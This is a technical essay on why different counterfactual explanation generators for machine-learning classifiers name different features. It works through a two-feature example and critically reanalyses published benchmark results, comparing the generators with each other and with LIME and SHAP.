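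Lowering $x_1$ alone gives a valid counterfactual, and so does lowering $x_2$ alone by 0.5. Each changes one feature, so the two tie for a generator that minimises the number of changed features.

Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points, changes both features. The shortest line to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes are in proportion to the coefficients:

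$$\frac{0.05}{0.45^2+0.1^2}\,(0.45,\;0.1)\approx(0.106,\;0.024).$$

If the generator instead minimises the largest single change (the L-infinity distance), it lowers both features equally, by $0.05/0.55\approx 0.091$. A plausibility objective gives the same counterfactual if all real cases lie on the line $x_1=x_2$, because a counterfactual that stays on the line has to lower both features by the same amount.

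Finally, a generator that rewards diversity returns one counterfactual that lowers $x_1$ and another that lowers $x_2$. DiCE's objective leads to this pair if we treat validity as a strict requirement and measure distance by total change. Let $s$ be the combined change in the two counterfactuals and $D$ the distance between them. With DiCE's usual weights, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{s}{4}-1+\frac{1}{(1+D)^2}.$$

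A larger $D$ is better, but $D$ can't exceed $s$. Since both features start at their maximum and can only fall, $D$ equals $s$ only if no feature changes in both counterfactuals. The minimum is at $s=1$, although a combined change of 0.611 would be enough to make both valid. So the reward for diversity makes the counterfactuals change different features and also pushes them further past the boundary than validity requires.

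| Objective | Fall in $x_1$ | Fall in $x_2$ | Change frequency of $x_1$ | Change frequency of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total change | 0.111 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fewest features | 0.111 or 0 | 0 or 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Least Euclidean distance | 0.106 | 0.024 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest largest change | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1 | 1 |
| Plausible, data on $x_1=x_2$ | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1 | 1 |
| Diverse pair | at least 0.111, in one | at least 0.5, in the other | 0.5 | 0.5 |

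Every counterfactual in the table is valid and optimal for its objective, so methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The example can't show how common disagreement is, because that depends on the coefficients. If they were 0.51 and 0.04, reducing $x_2$ to 0 would lower the score by only 0.04, so every valid counterfactual would have to change $x_1$.

Some of the disagreement also comes only from set size. Minimizing total change gives a set of one feature and minimizing Euclidean distance gives a set of two, so feature disagreement is 0% in one direction and 50% in the other, the same as chance for sets of those sizes. Disagreement exceeds chance only where one generator changes $x_1$ alone and another changes $x_2$ alone.

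### A shared set of valid changes, ranked differently

Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove a general version of this in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. They consider any method that always returns an explanation, uses only new feature values, and always changes the decision. Every such method amounts to ranking the possible changes, with valid ones above the rest, and returning whichever ranks highest. Methods that minimise a distance all fit this description and differ only in the ranking.

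The ranking affects which features are named only if a decision has valid counterfactuals that change different features. In one of Amgoud and Cooper's examples, a classifier uses the temperature and a friend's favourite activity to decide where to take the friend. It picks the beach on every hot day and on no other, so any counterfactual for a hot day has to change the temperature. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, it picks the mountains. Hot weather would change that to the beach, and a preference for reading would change it to the cinema, so one generator could name the temperature and another the activity.

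There are reasonable arguments for several ways of ranking counterfactuals. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) defends ranking by total change because the effort of changing independent features adds up. It also defends ranking by the number of features changed, because a person may only be able to work on a few at a time, even if that takes more effort in total. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, offers both total change and the largest single change.

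The choice of distance function also affects the counterfactuals that real generators return. Schleich and Zhang varied only the distance function in GeCo. In four tests that required between one and four changes, GeCo changed 1.7, 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4 features on average when the distance measured only the average size of the change. When they added a penalty for each changed feature, GeCo changed only as many features as necessary.

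### Rescaling a feature

Adding up changes in different features requires a common scale. Suppose each unit of change in $x_1$ has weight $c_1$ and each unit of change in $x_2$ has weight $c_2$. Lowering $x_1$ alone then gives a weighted change of $0.111c_1$, and lowering $x_2$ alone gives $0.5c_2$. When $c_1$ is more than 4.5 times $c_2$, the counterfactual with the smallest weighted change lowers $x_2$ instead of $x_1$.

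For the same data, classifier and case, common scaling rules can produce counterfactuals that change different features. Suppose both features range from 0 to 1, but the median absolute deviation is 0.02 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$. Dividing by the range gives a unit change in either feature the same weight, so $x_1$ changes. Dividing by the median absolute deviation gives a unit change in $x_1$ five times the weight of one in $x_2$, so $x_2$ changes instead.

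*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two lenders with different training data. One lender's scaling equates a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and the other's equates it with $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either an $8,000 raise or one more year in her job. On the $5,000 scale, the raise counts as 1.6 years, so the explanation is the extra year, which is the smaller change. On the $10,000 scale, the raise counts as only 0.8 years, so the explanation is the raise. Barocas and colleagues call this scaling somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view, since it reflects the spread of the data rather than how hard the change is to make.

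Wachter and colleagues saw this effect when they tested a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would raise one student's below-average predicted score to the average. When race was restricted to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals found with all three distances left this student's race unchanged.

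| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Grades have a much smaller range than exam scores, so the unscaled distance treats a large change in grades as small and produces an absurd grade average. The counterfactuals from both squared distances change both features, so comparing only the sets of changed features would count them as in full agreement. But one relies mainly on changing the grade average, and the other almost entirely on changing the exam score.

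### Fixed features and correlated substitutes

If an analyst doesn't allow $x_1$ to change, the only way to reverse the decision is to lower $x_2$ by 0.5. If the analyst fixes $x_2$ instead, the generator lowers $x_1$. The two counterfactuals change different features, even though the generator and its objective are the same. Limits can also force counterfactuals to agree on a feature. If $x_2$ may not fall below 0.6, changing it can lower the score by at most 0.04, so every valid counterfactual has to change $x_1$.

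*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack but would not have warned him if he were a woman. That explanation is correct but gives him nothing to act on. The paper's remedy is to assign an infinite cost to changing gender, so that the search turns to things like daily habits. But Barocas and colleagues point out that focusing on easy changes may conceal that a decision largely depended on something immutable, such as race.

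Correlated features can also make valid counterfactuals differ. Suppose the two features are near-duplicates, such as monthly and yearly salary on a common scale, and each has a coefficient of 0.275. Lowering either one by 0.182 reverses the decision, and so does any split with the same total. Two generators that minimise total change could each choose a different feature and appear to disagree completely, even though both features measure salary.

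The way a dataset records an attribute can also affect which explanation a method gives. Fernández-Loría and colleagues list three explanations for one credit refusal: the loan amount was above average, the applicant's income was below average, and two credit-score features were below average. The three explanations share no features, and moving the features in any one of them to their average values would reverse the decision. The two credit-score features are the upper and lower ends of one score range. A generator that minimises the number of changed features would therefore pass over the credit score, but it might not if the dataset had stored the score in one column.

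A plausibility objective tends to change correlated features together. How much the plausible counterfactual differs from the nearest one depends on how tightly the features are linked. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ can differ by up to 0.05 in real cases, the plausible counterfactual with the least total change lowers $x_1$ by 0.1 and $x_2$ by 0.05. If they can differ by up to 0.12, lowering $x_1$ alone is already plausible, so both objectives give the same counterfactual.

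### Curved boundaries and the form of the rule

All of this happens with a straight decision boundary. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use small models to show how the form of the rule also affects which explanations exist. Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone who has missed payments or high debts. An applicant with both problems has to fix both, so every valid counterfactual changes both features. If the bank refuses only people who have both problems, fixing either one is enough, so different generators can change different features.

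A curved boundary can make the nearest change different from the one that the slope at the case suggests. Suppose we subtract a term from the earlier score, so that the output is 1 if

$$0.45x_1+0.1x_2-4(1-x_2)^2\ge 0.5.$$

At $(1,1)$ the extra term and its slope are both zero, so a tiny change in $x_1$ still has 4.5 times the effect of the same change in $x_2$. But the effect of $x_2$ grows as it falls. Lowering $x_2$ alone by 0.1 now reaches the boundary, while lowering $x_1$ alone still takes 0.111, so the smallest total change is in $x_2$. A search that starts with the steepest slope will probably stop at the counterfactual that lowers $x_1$, because shifting a little of the change to $x_2$ increases the total before reducing it.

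### Incomplete search

Most generators don't guarantee that they find the best counterfactual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes existing methods as mostly heuristics. Mothilal and colleagues, for instance, start DiCE's gradient search at random points and stop it after at most 5,000 steps. Two generators with the same objective can return different features because at least one didn't reach the optimum.

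Processing after the search can also change the result. DiCE resets continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the counterfactual remains valid. If its search ended at $(0.88, 0.97)$, resetting $x_2$ to 1 would give a score of 0.496, still below 0.5, and shrink the change set from two features to one. The same step would make the exact Euclidean optimum invalid, because that point is already at the threshold.

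Mothilal and Tan ran two generators on the two-feature model, and neither matched the exact answer. Their version of Wachter and colleagues' method had change frequencies of 1.0 for $x_1$ and 0.975 for $x_2$, although minimising total change exactly would give 1 and 0. DiCE's frequencies were 0.975 and 0.967, where an ideal diverse pair would give 0.5 and 0.5. This is probably because a search from a random starting point rarely brings a feature back to exactly 1, and change frequency counts any difference, however small. An imprecise search can therefore also make generators with different objectives produce more similar change frequencies than exact solutions would.

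### Whether different neighbourhoods explain the disagreement

Researchers have a well-developed explanation for disagreement among attribution methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight of these methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, do the same thing in different ways. Each replaces the model $f$ near a case $x_0$ with a simple model $g$, usually a linear one:

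$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration of the case, $\mathcal Z$ is the neighbourhood from which the method draws it, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ there. Some methods add a little random noise to each feature, while others switch whole features off. Han and colleagues prove that any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has, in some other neighbourhood, an error at least as large as the gap between $f$ and the best simple model. They conclude that the methods disagree because they approximate $f$ over different neighbourhoods and measure error differently.

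One experiment used a neural network trained to predict life expectancy from 20 features. It altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. Methods that switch features off did best when the test replaced feature values with zero, and methods based on small changes did best when the test added noise.

However, if the model is simple enough to belong to $\mathcal G$, the theorem's gap is zero, and one explanation can be right everywhere. The score $0.45x_1+0.1x_2$ is such a model. For a linear score, the methods that add noise recover the coefficients, and the others recover each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. At $(1,1)$ these are the same, so all eight methods in their idealised form give 0.45 and 0.1. The counterfactual objectives still give different results in this case, so differences between neighbourhoods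 can't be the reason.

For the 0-or-1 output, which isn't linear, the choice of neighbourhood does affect attribution. When Mothilal and Tan had SHAP compare the case with the median of the data, it gave $x_1$ a score of 1.0 and $x_2$ a score of 0. When they used the whole training set instead, the scores were 0.69 and 0.28.

A counterfactual is an exact claim that one particular point gets a different decision, and it holds whatever happens at other points. If the counterfactual is truly the nearest, no closer point can have a different class. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls this a strong counterfactual. In the two-feature model, finding the counterfactual with the least total change guarantees that the decision stays the same within a diamond around the case. Minimising Euclidean distance guarantees this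 within a disc, and minimising the largest single change guarantees it within a square. These guarantees cover different neighbourhoods but are all true at once, whereas two linear approximations with different coefficients contradict each other. Günther and colleagues add that practical algorithms only search locally, so they usually return a weak counterfactual, which guarantees nothing about other points.

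Part of the argument also applies to generators that follow the model's slope. On the curved boundary above, the slope near the case points towards changing $x_1$, and only a search that looks further finds the smaller change in $x_2$. So two generators with the same objective can return different counterfactuals if they search different areas around the case.

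## Ten generators compared on forty datasets

The two-feature example shows that valid counterfactuals can change different features, but not how often this happens with real data and generators. The largest experiment on this question is a 2024 study by Brughmans and colleagues, which is also the source of the widow example. To their knowledge, it was the first to measure disagreement among counterfactual methods.

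### The experiment

The researchers used 40 tabular datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection. The datasets have between 5 and 168 features and between 512 and 48,842 cases, and each case belongs to one of two classes. On each dataset, they trained a random forest and a neural network, then drew 200 cases from the test data. Ten generators each tried to find one counterfactual per case and classifier. SHAP and Anchors explained the same decisions. Anchors returns an if-then rule under which the decision almost always stays the same. With 12 methods, two classifiers, 40 datasets and 200 cases per dataset, there were 192,000 explanations in total.

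That total is the number of attempts to find a counterfactual. In Brughmans and colleagues' earlier NICE benchmark, which used the same datasets and the same ten generators, about 19% of attempts failed.

The ten generators are also less varied than they appear. Four are versions of NICE, and the published settings show that WIT ran from the NICE code too. GeCo was the genetic search in the DiCE software library, and "DiCE" was the same library's random sampling. The study's overview lists "DiCE" as gradient descent, but because the study used random sampling, the results don't test the gradient objective with a reward for diversity.

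Brughmans and colleagues split the generators by aim. Six are designed to produce counterfactuals that are plausible as well as close to the original case, and the other four are designed only for closeness. If disagreement came mainly from the difference in aims, it should be small within each group.

| Group | Span, random forest | Span, neural network | Exclusion, random forest | Exclusion, neural network |
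|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: CBR, CFproto, WIT, GeCo, NICE (basic), NICE (plausibility) | 57.5% | 59.2% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Proximity: DiCE, SEDC, NICE (proximity), NICE (sparsity) | 37.4% | 35.6% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| All ten generators | 62.1% | 63.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| All ten, Anchors and SHAP | 73.9% | 72.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Exclusion is close to 100% in every row, but a single generator that changes few features is enough to cause this. Span varies more. It is 20.1 points higher in the plausibility group under the random forest and 23.6 points higher under the neural network.

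Brughmans and colleagues attribute this gap to the number of features that the generators change, and their figures support that explanation. The comparison is clearest among the five generators that always find a counterfactual. With the random forest, the three in the plausibility group change 40.6% of the features on average, compared with 17.2% for the two in the proximity group. This 23.4-point difference is slightly larger than the gap in span. The plausibility group also has six generators while the proximity group has four, and adding generators can increase span but not reduce it. So the gap isn't evidence that generators that seek plausibility disagree more among themselves.

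NICE (basic) returns a neighbour whole, and the three optimised versions of NICE copy values from that same neighbour. They therefore only change features that NICE (basic) also changes, and add nothing to the span of any group that contains NICE (basic). So at most seven of the ten generators can contribute to the overall span. Adding the proximity group to the plausibility group raises the span by 4.6 points under the random forest, all of it from DiCE and SEDC.

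### Why span differs between datasets

The span of all ten generators ranges from about 20% on two chess datasets to 100% on several others. Brughmans and colleagues checked whether this variation could be explained by the number of features or by the classifier's AUC, a measure of how well it separates the two classes. The correlations with span were weak, between −0.04 and 0.23, and they concluded that the variation seemed random. With only 40 datasets, though, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value from about −0.09 to 0.51.

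They didn't test the type of feature, which makes a large difference. Grouping their published results by feature type gives these averages:

| Features in the dataset | Datasets | Span, random forest | Span, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numerical | 10 | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| Mixed | 16 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| All categorical | 14 | 41.5% | 44.8% |

The likely reason is that two real cases seldom have exactly the same value of a continuous feature. WIT and NICE (basic) return a real case, so on numerical data they change nearly every feature, if only by a tiny amount, and either one alone can bring the span close to 100%. The one clear exception among the numerical datasets, *spambase*, fits this explanation. It contains emails represented mostly by word frequencies, many of which are zero in both cases, and its span is only 35.7% under the random forest. A high span on numerical data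 can therefore arise even if every generator changes the same features.

The evidence that the classifier hardly matters is a correlation above 99%, across datasets, between the spans for the random forest and the neural network. But span measures how many features the generators collectively change, not which ones. If the generators changed five of 14 features for one classifier and a different five for the other, the span would be 35.7% both times. Some of the correlation also arises because the feature types are the same for each classifier, and WIT's neighbour is too, as long as both classifiers assign the relevant cases to the same classes.

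Some evidence suggests that the two classifiers do need different changes. In the NICE benchmark, Brughmans and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals for the neural network would also change the random forest's decision. Only 68.3% of those generated by NICE (sparsity) did.

### How many features GeCo changes

According to Brughmans and colleagues, GeCo changes more features than any other generator, averaging 74.0% under the random forest and 73.6% under the neural network. They use this to explain why it disagrees so much with the others. These figures can't be right for the counterfactuals GeCo actually found, at least if they were measured on the same basis as the spans, because a group's span is never smaller than any member's change set, and the span of all ten generators is only 62.1%.

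CBR can change at most two features, and the smallest dataset has five, so the average share of features it changes can't exceed 40%. The reported averages are 55.1% and 44.1%, probably because the calculation treated a failed search as a change to every feature. In the NICE benchmark, CBR failed in 51.7% of cases under the random forest, which would account for nearly all of the 55.1%.

The same correction would lower GeCo's average to about 34% under the random forest and 47% under the neural network. These estimates are rough because the failure rates come from the other benchmark and may not carry over exactly. The study's own table of distances also suggests a figure below 74%. GeCo's counterfactuals differ from those of NICE (sparsity) in 44.3% of features, and NICE (sparsity) changes 15.7% of features, so GeCo would change at most about 60% of features on average, if both averages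 cover similar cases.

The averages for WIT and the four versions of NICE don't have this problem, because those generators never fail. Theirs are the only published averages that give a dependable chance baseline.

### Which pairs agree

The next table gives feature disagreement for every pair of generators under the random forest, rounded to whole percentages. Each cell shows the share of features changed by the row's generator that the column's generator leaves alone. For example, NICE (sparsity) leaves alone 54% of the features that WIT changes, but WIT leaves alone only 3% of the features that NICE (sparsity) changes. The bottom row gives the disagreement expected by chance, which is 100% minus the average share of features that the column's generator changes.

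| | WIT | NICE (basic) | NICE (plaus.) | NICE (prox.) | NICE (spars.) | CBR | SEDC | CFproto | DiCE | GeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIT | – | 5 | 26 | 49 | 54 | 82 | 78 | 56 | 64 | 40 |
| NICE (basic) | 4 | – | 23 | 47 | 52 | 82 | 79 | 56 | 64 | 41 |
| NICE (plausibility) | 4 | 0 | – | 37 | 40 | 78 | 70 | 54 | 60 | 41 |
| NICE (proximity) | 3 | 0 | 14 | – | 17 | 75 | 67 | 51 | 54 | 42 |
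| NICE (sparsity) | 3 | 0 | 12 | 8 | – | 72 | 63 | 51 | 54 | 43 |
| CBR | 14 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | – | 39 | 37 | 35 | 29 |
| SEDC | 20 | 21 | 28 | 33 | 34 | 64 | – | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| CFproto | 21 | 21 | 34 | 45 | 48 | 72 | 62 | – | 45 | 30 |
| DiCE | 33 | 32 | 43 | 55 | 59 | 80 | 71 | 52 | – | 44 |
| GeCo | 36 | 37 | 51 | 69 | 73 | 87 | 82 | 63 | 70 | – |
| **Chance** | **55** | **56** | **67** | **81** | **84** | | | | | |

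The average over all 90 comparisons is 43% under the random forest and 45% under the neural network. Comparisons among WIT and the four NICE versions lower it, since they average only 20%. Without them, the average is 50% under the random forest and 52% under the neural network. So when two generators come from different families, about half of the features that one changes are not changed by the other.

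In the five columns with a chance baseline, every figure is below that baseline. SEDC shows the clearest difference from chance outside the NICE family. Only 34% of the features it changes are missing from the change sets of NICE (sparsity), compared with 84% expected by chance.

SEDC sometimes fails, and NICE (sparsity) might change more features than usual in the cases where SEDC succeeds. That would lower the chance level, but not enough to bring SEDC up to it. SEDC succeeded in 72.0% of cases in the NICE benchmark. Even if NICE (sparsity) had changed no features in the remaining cases, its average in SEDC's successful cases would be 15.7/0.72, or 21.8%, and the chance level would still be 78%. If all cases have equal weight in the averages, the same calculation puts CBR, CFproto and DiCE below chance as well. GeCo fails too often for the calculation to show whether it is below chance.

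Most of these generators therefore agree with NICE (sparsity) more than their set sizes alone would produce. This may be partly because the classifier relies on a few features and most generators find some of them. Some of the agreement may also be unrelated to the classifier. In mixed data, a neighbour's value or an average value almost always differs from the original for a numerical feature and often matches it for a categorical one, so generators that borrow such values will tend to change the same numerical features. Averages over all 40 datasets can't separate the two explanations, but results for individual pairs of generators on the all-categorical datasets could.

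The table also shows why the comparison within and between groups is misleading. GeCo's average disagreement is 54.8% with the rest of the plausibility group and 73.5% with the proximity group. DiCE, which belongs to the proximity group, averages 62.0% with the rest of its own group and 47.4% with the plausibility group. Both disagree more with the proximity group, which changes fewer features. Chance would predict this, so these averages don't show whether sharing an aim makes generators agree.

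### Jaccard similarity and the map of distances

An appendix to the study gives one minus the Jaccard similarity for each pair. Converted back to similarities, the results look like this:

| Pair | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| WIT and NICE (basic) | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| NICE (proximity) and NICE (sparsity) | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| WIT and GeCo | 49.4% | 52.3% |
| WIT and CFproto | 41.3% | 43.5% |
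| SEDC and NICE (sparsity) | 32.6% | 31.9% |
| DiCE and CFproto | 25.5% | 26.2% |
| SEDC and CBR | 17.3% | 16.9% |
| GeCo and CBR | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| Average of the 10 pairs among WIT and NICE | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Average of the other 35 pairs | 25.1% | 25.3% |

GeCo and CBR have low similarity partly because they change different numbers of features. If one generator changes two features and the other changes ten, their similarity can't exceed 20%, even if the larger set contains the smaller one. Comparing SEDC with NICE (sparsity) is a better test of whether two searches with the same aim agree. They share a greedy procedure and differ mainly in the replacement values they try. Their similarity is about a third, far below that of two NICE versions that use the same neighbour. This suggests that the choice of replacement values strongly affects which features a generator changes, although SEDC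 and NICE also differ in other settings.

Brughmans and colleagues also mapped the generators, placing two close together if their counterfactuals have the same values for most features. The map is a poor guide to whether generators change the same features. SEDC and CBR are close on it, differing in only 13.6% of features under the random forest, but their Jaccard similarity is only 17.3%. Both change few features, and the distance counts every feature that neither changes as a match. Two generators that each change one feature out of 20, and never the same one, would differ in only 10% of features.

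### Whether counterfactual methods disagree more than attribution methods

Brughmans and colleagues suggest that counterfactual methods may disagree more than attribution methods do. They acknowledge that a direct comparison with earlier studies is difficult, and the figure they cite for contrast comes from a measure that guaranteed full agreement. Their own experiment can't settle the question either, because it includes only one attribution method, SHAP, and so can't measure how much attribution methods disagree with each other. They left out LIME because its explanations change with the random samples it draws.

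They conclude that SHAP and Anchors disagree with the generators more than the generators disagree with one another. They treated SHAP's seven most important features as its explanation. Under the random forest, 80.9% of the features that NICE (sparsity) changes are missing from SHAP's list. If that list had always contained seven features, or all of them in smaller datasets, about 51% would be missing by chance, so the two methods would overlap less than expected by chance.

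A problem with the count is more likely. The *xd6* dataset has nine features, so seven from SHAP alone would span 77.8% of them. But under the random forest, all 12 methods together span only 53.6% on average, so SHAP must often have supplied fewer than seven. Without the actual sizes of SHAP's lists, there is no chance level to compare these results with, so they can't show how far SHAP and the generators differ.

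Anchors raises another issue, because the features that keep a decision in place may differ from those a counterfactual changes. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example with three yes-or-no features. The classifier returns 1 if $x_3$ is 1, or if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, so it returns 0 for the case $(1,0,0)$. An exact rule for that result names both $x_2$ and $x_3$, because both must stay at 0 to guarantee it. Changing either one reverses the result, so a counterfactual that changes as few features as possible names only one. Both explanations are correct, even though the counterfactual omits half of the rule's features.

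Every minimal set of features that guarantees a decision shares at least one feature with every minimal set that can reverse it. This is true of exact explanations, but the version of Anchors in the 40-dataset study accepted rules that hold 95% of the time.

### Newer benchmarks and comparisons

More recent work has mostly compared the quality of counterfactuals, not the features they change. The CEL benchmark, released by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (July 2026), covers 14 methods and 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for predicting a number. Ten of the methods explain single cases, and the other four explain a group of cases or a whole dataset. All 14 methods use the same data splits, preprocessing and trained models.

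CEL scores methods on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility, and no method is best on all four. Among the methods for single cases, DiCE changed the fewest features and CADEX stayed closest to the original. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both learn what realistic data look like, combined near-perfect validity with high plausibility. None of these scores measures agreement between methods, but every method in CEL returns results in the same format, so a comparison of which features each method changes would be fairly easy to add.

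Such a comparison would have to specify each method's implementation as well as its name. CEL includes a method called SACE and cites the same paper for it that Brughmans and colleagues cite for CBR. SACE's counterfactuals fitted the data best in CEL. CBR's counterfactuals ranked last or nearly last for plausibility in the NICE benchmark, which gave failed searches the worst rank.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites experiments in which even very similar methods changed significantly different features. In the 40-dataset study, the most similar generators, such as NICE (proximity) and NICE (sparsity), had the most similar change sets, but SEDC and NICE (sparsity) differed considerably even though their search procedures are nearly identical.

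*From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026) directly compares generators' output on a synthetic dataset of 98,058 car insurance policies, using a model that predicts how often a driver will make a claim. For 1,000 drivers, it looks for changes that would lower the prediction by 10%. Only three of the nine features could change: when the driver is on the road at rush hour, whether they accelerate very hard, and whether they brake very hard. The last column shows how many of each generator's counterfactuals also appeared among those of the others.

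| Generator | Counterfactuals per driver | Features changed | Also found by other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 1.42 | 1.22 | 94% |
| MOC | 1.37 | 1.09 | 74% |
| WIT | 4.34 | 1.48 | 48% |
| DiCE | 5.15 | 1.60 | 0% |

This is a stricter test than comparing change sets, since the new values have to match too. But each driver has only 15 possible counterfactuals, because the rush-hour feature has four possible values and the other two have two each. Not all of these counterfactuals lower the prediction enough. WIT's figure is lower partly because its lists are longer, and NICE and MOC return too few counterfactuals to match every entry.

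DiCE's 0% overlap is hard to believe. If one generator picked five of the 15 possibilities at random and another picked four, their lists would share nothing for only about 15% of drivers. Zero overlap across 1,000 drivers looks more like a failure to match records between programs, especially as DiCE ran in Python and the other three in R. Fernandes Machado and Huang instead read it as a sign that DiCE complements the others.

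A stricter target also required the upper end of the model's uncertainty range to meet the goal. At most 3.8% of any generator's recommendations passed. Those that did changed 2.69 of the three features on average, up from 1.40 without the requirement, and MOC's changed all three. With only three features available, generators that meet the stricter target have to select nearly the same ones.

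## Comparisons of importance scores and rankings

Two rankings derived from counterfactuals can differ because they use different generators or different scoring rules. Comparing the generators alone requires using the same scoring rule for all of them, which most studies don't do.

*Evaluating the Explainers* (Swamy, Radmehr et al., 2022) compared five methods (LIME, two variants of SHAP, DiCE and CEM) on neural networks that predict whether students will pass an online course. CEM looks for features that must stay absent for a prediction to hold. The researchers ran all five methods on the same students in each of five courses, and found that the choice of method affected the importance scores more than the choice of course did. But this doesn't show whether DiCE and CEM find different counterfactuals, because the researchers also scored the two methods differently. They used DiCE's built-in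 importance scores, but scored CEM by the size of each change and the feature's standard deviation.

### Change frequency compared with LIME and SHAP

Mothilal and Tan applied the same importance score to two counterfactual generators, DiCE and their version of Wachter and colleagues' method (the "Wachter generator" below). They trained classifiers on three datasets: Adult-Income (census records reduced to eight features), LendingClub (loans, eight features) and German-Credit (20 features). For 200 test cases from each dataset, they generated up to eight counterfactuals per case with each generator. They measured how often the counterfactuals changed each feature, averaged this frequency over the cases, and correlated the averages with the average LIME and SHAP scores.

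On LendingClub, the counterfactual scores correlated well with LIME and SHAP scores. One feature dominates this dataset, a seven-level loan grade that the lender bases partly on the borrower's credit score. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. If one of eight features scores far higher than the rest, the correlation mostly reflects whether both methods rank that feature first. High correlations on LendingClub therefore provide little evidence that the methods agree on the other seven features.

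On Adult-Income, the correlation between the counterfactual methods and the attribution methods fell as the number of counterfactuals per case grew. LIME ranked weekly working hours sixth on average, but the Wachter generator changed them almost as often as LIME's top three features. DiCE changed working hours nearly twice as often as sex, which LIME ranked fourth. A generator that has to produce eight different counterfactuals soon runs out of obvious changes and has to change other features.

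The largest differences were on the German-Credit dataset. In 98% of cases, DiCE's top two features were the number of credits the applicant already had and the number of people they had to support. LIME ranked these 13th and 18th. The Wachter generator's top feature was the credit amount, which LIME ranked 16th. DiCE's correlation with LIME and SHAP was below 0.25 however many counterfactuals it generated, and it could turn negative as that number grew. The Wachter generator correlated moderately with LIME and SHAP but less with DiCE, even though DiCE is also a counterfactual generator.

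This is direct evidence that two generators can rank features differently even when the classifier, cases and score are the same. However, it covers only one pair of generators, and the gap was clearest on one dataset.

DiCE's reward for diversity is a plausible explanation, and Mothilal and Tan conclude that counterfactual and attribution methods agree more without it. In their supplement, however, they ran DiCE with diversity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the resulting scores correlated above 0.96 on every dataset. Either a small reward already has nearly the full effect, or something else about the two generators matters. Running DiCE with a weight of zero would help to distinguish these explanations.

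Averages can also hide disagreement about individual cases. LIME and SHAP had very similar average scores on Adult-Income, but paired t-tests found that LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher, while SHAP tended to rank race, occupation and type of employer higher. DiCE's ranks differed significantly from LIME's for every feature and from SHAP's for every feature except marital status. But these tests also compare averages, and with 200 cases a small but consistent difference can be statistically significant.

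### Necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and Tan also used counterfactuals to test the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest. They call a feature's value necessary if changing that feature alone can reverse the decision, and sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change. In the earlier two-feature model, lowering either feature far enough from $(1,1)$ reverses the decision, so both values are necessary and neither is sufficient.

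To measure both properties, they ask a generator for $k$ counterfactuals for each of $N$ cases and count the distinct valid ones it finds. Let $V_{\text{only }j}$ be the count when only feature $j$ may change, $V_{\text{all but }j}$ the count when every other feature may change, and $V_{\text{all}}$ the count with no restriction. Then

$$\text{necessity}(j)=\frac{V_{\text{only }j}}{kN},\qquad \text{sufficiency}(j)=\frac{V_{\text{all}}-V_{\text{all but }j}}{kN}.$$

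They tested the three highest-ranked features for each case, one at a time:

| Dataset | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| German-Credit | never above 50%, often below 30% | near 0 |
| Adult-Income | low, though less so than on German-Credit | near 0 |
| LendingClub | almost 100% for LIME's top feature with one counterfactual, falling quickly with more | below 20% for the top feature with DiCE |

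Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, so the LIME and SHAP rankings contained useful information. The exception was LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education. Even changing the top three features together didn't reverse every decision when the generator had to find more than one counterfactual.

Some of the necessity scores are low because of how necessity is calculated. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can produce only one distinct counterfactual. If the generator has to find eight, the feature's necessity can't exceed 12.5%, even if changing it always reverses the decision. The loan grade has six other values, so its necessity can't exceed 75%. The features outside the top three reached almost 100% on German-Credit, but there were 17 of them, and the generator could change them in any combination.

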